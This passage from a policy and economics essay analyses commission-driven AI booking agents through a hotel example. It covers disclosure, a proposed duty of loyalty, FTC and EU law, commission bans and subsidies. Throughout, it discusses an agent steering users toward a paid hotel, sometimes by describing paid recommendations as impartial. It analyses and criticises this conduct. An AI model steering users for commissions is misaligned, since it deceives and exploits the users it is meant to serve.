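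Disclosure may do harm even when it works. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, argue that commissions make advisers respond to suppliers' circumstances. Suppose hotel B offers a high commission because it has empty rooms, while hotel A is nearly full. The commission gives the agent a reason to fill B's empty rooms. If disclosure makes guests suspicious of every recommendation for B, the hotel gains less from paying commissions, and more of its rooms stay empty.

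This argument depends on the adviser caring about the customer as well as the commission. Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* reports that disclosure is good policy if the broker's future reputation doesn't matter. If users rarely notice steering, an AI agent's operator may have little reason to worry about its reputation, which strengthens the case for disclosure. A lower room price could also fill B's empty rooms, and the guest would see the whole benefit.

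Platforms may resist labels for commercial reasons. *LLMAdBench* (2026) suggests that an ad inside an AI answer may read more smoothly without a label but feel intrusive with one. The benchmark keeps the question, the answer and the ad fixed while varying the placement and the label, so it can separate annoyance at the ad's position from annoyance at learning that someone paid for it.

### A legal duty of loyalty

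Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act in June, a US bill that would impose a duty of loyalty towards users. Large online platforms would have to let the agents it covers, called *custodial user agents*, act for users. Users could switch agents freely, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would keep a register of approved agents.

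According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), users could not waive the duties, which include avoiding self-dealing and keeping records that can be audited in real time. The draft also bans the use of user data for advertising, profiling or sale, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*. This would remove one kind of side-value. The duty of loyalty would also cover platforms' own assistants, so Amazon would have to make sure that Alexa served the interests of customers who shopped through it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner makes a first foray into agentic AI regulation*. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the draft doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and act as if they were the user.

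Stanford HAI proposes treating both the companies that train models and the companies that turn them into agents as fiduciaries. These companies would have to act in users' best interests, free from undisclosed conflicts. This wording might allow a commission that the user knows about. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* similarly cites a definition of loyalty that forbids self-dealing without the beneficiary's consent. An agent could then openly share a commission with the user, an arrangement that a rule against every conflict would forbid.

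The stricter view in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* requires a company to eliminate a conflict if it can. If it can't, it must keep the conflict from affecting its judgment, for example by separating the teams responsible for revenue from those that design the agent, or by giving independent reviewers access to its training procedures. If that fails too, it must stop the activity. The paper argues that separation is harder for AI than for human advisers. A financial adviser's commission is distinct from the advice, but a company may train its model directly on a measure of commercial success, such as how long users stay.

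The legal concept of a duty of loyalty may not fit AI agents. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that the model's trainer, the application developer, the providers of tools and data, and the user all influence an AI agent's behaviour, and none of them alone fits the legal role of an agent. It adds that duties such as loyalty assume motives that software lacks. A possible answer, proposed in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, is to place the duty on companies instead of software and divide it according to what each company controls. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) objects that these proposals rely on the common law of agency and leave out other traditions, such as civil law.

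Legal scholars Khan and Pozen doubted that courts could enforce loyalty on the scale required by earlier proposals for digital platforms, and feared that the fiduciary label would displace stronger measures. In the hotel example, an operator that cares only about money will obey if it expects disobedience to cost more than it earns. Suppose steering a user to B brings in $30, and a regulator detects one case in a hundred. The penalty for each detected case must then exceed $3,000, so making the operator return the $30 would hardly deter it.

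### What the law already requires

Until such a duty exists, users depend on more general rules. In the United States, the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, explains that companies are liable under consumer protection law for what their AI agents do. An agent that described a paid recommendation as impartial would clearly be deceptive. It is harder to challenge an agent that steers users through emphasis while making only true statements. The current FTC chair argued in 2024 that a practice counts as unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't avoid. A user can often avoid B by checking other hotels. The United States also has no general federal ban on companies favouring their own products, although antitrust law can apply if this harms competition.

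The European Union has more specific rules. Its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires companies that show search results to clearly disclose payments for a higher ranking, which can include higher commissions. If this applies to an agent's list of hotels, the agent has to label B but doesn't have to reveal the $30. The Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers, from ranking their own products above similar ones from other companies. Booking.com is a gatekeeper, but a hotel that pays it a high commission is not its own product, so this ban wouldn't obviously stop its agent from favouring the hotel.

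EU rules on commissions are strictest for financial advice. Investment advisers who call themselves independent may not keep commissions from the companies whose products they recommend, but other advisers may if they disclose the commission and it improves the service. *Ban on Commission in Financial Services Markets* (Eckhardt and Kotovskaia, 2023) describes the controversy after an EU commissioner suggested a broader ban in late 2022. The rules on financial advice don't cover hotel bookings.

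### Banning commissions

A ban on commissions makes the intermediary passive, so it can follow the user's preference. The table compares the average gain per request under this and other arrangements, relative to always booking A, when *d* and *s* are uniform between $0 and $60.

| Arrangement | User | Operator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator always books B and keeps the commission | −$30 | $30 | $0 |
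| A ban on commissions, so the operator books A | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $30 for the user if both parties accept B | $3.75 | $3.75 | $7.50 |
| 90% of a disclosed commission for users who accept B | $8.10 | $1.80 | $9.90 |

The ban leaves users $30 better off and the operator $30 worse off than under unrestricted steering, so the total is unchanged. But both parties would do better under either arrangement that pays users for accepting B. The case for a ban is therefore strongest where nobody can verify commissions or ensure that users receive their share.

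A ban costs more if the side-value pays for the service. In the earlier example of a task that costs $1, the operator would serve no one, and the average gain of 50 cents per request would disappear.

Britain and the Netherlands banned commissions on retail investment advice in 2013. BEUC (2019), a European consumer organisation that supports such bans, cites a 2014 study for the British regulator in which sales fell for products that had previously paid high commissions, which suggests that commissions had influenced the advice. In the Netherlands, customers now pay advisers an upfront fee. ODISSEI's *Consequences of a ban on commission based financial advice* says that these fees can be substantial and that, according to industry reports, fewer households sought advice after the ban. The industry has an interest in that conclusion, but one would expect demand to fall when a service that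 seemed free has a visible price.

A narrower rule could require every hotel to pay the agent the same amount per booking, say $15. The operator would then have no reason to prefer B to A, and the service could still be free. A uniform percentage would not work, because it would still favour expensive rooms. But even with a fixed amount, the agent would earn more from a hotel booking than from telling the user to stay with friends, and hotels could no longer use higher commissions to fill empty rooms.

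### Paying for a neutral agent

If side-value can't fund the agent, users might. Replacing ChatGPT's advertising income would take at most about $3 per user per year if everyone paid the same. A voluntary charge would probably have to be higher, because the users most willing to pay to avoid ads may also be the ones advertisers pay most to reach. In the hotel example, users who would otherwise always end up at B lose $30 on average, so they should be willing to pay up to $30 for an agent that books A. The operator would lose exactly the same amount in commissions. If commissions are usually smaller than the harm they cause, a user-paid agent is worthwhile for both sides.

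A subscription alone doesn't make an agent loyal. A $30 commission is as attractive to the operator after the user has paid as it was before, so the subscription has to come with a ban on commissions or some way to verify the agent's choices. Users may also underestimate what free advice costs them, because if they don't notice the steering, they see a choice between an agent that costs $5 a booking and one that costs nothing.

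An outside subsidy lets the user and the operator keep the commission and still agree on the efficient hotel. Full efficiency requires a subsidy of $10 per request but raises the gain by only $1.56 over the best unsubsidised rule. The two parties receive the $10, but if each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 30 cents, raising the $10 costs $3, which is more than the $1.56 gained.

A small subsidy does better because it pays for the most valuable missed bookings first. A subsidy of $3.83 per request lets the parties switch to B whenever *s* exceeds *d* by at least $7.50, instead of the usual $15. This adds $1.13 to the average gain, while the remaining $6.17 of the full subsidy would add only 43 cents. At a tax cost of 30 cents per dollar, the best subsidy is about $1.65, with a net benefit of only 14 cents per request.

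A government seems unlikely to do this for hotel bookings. An employer has a better reason to pay for its staff's travel agent, since it also pays for the rooms and loses working time when an employee stays too far from a meeting. It could pay a flat fee for a passive agent and require any commissions to go to the company. The employer would then care about both *d* and *s*, and the agent would have no stake in either.
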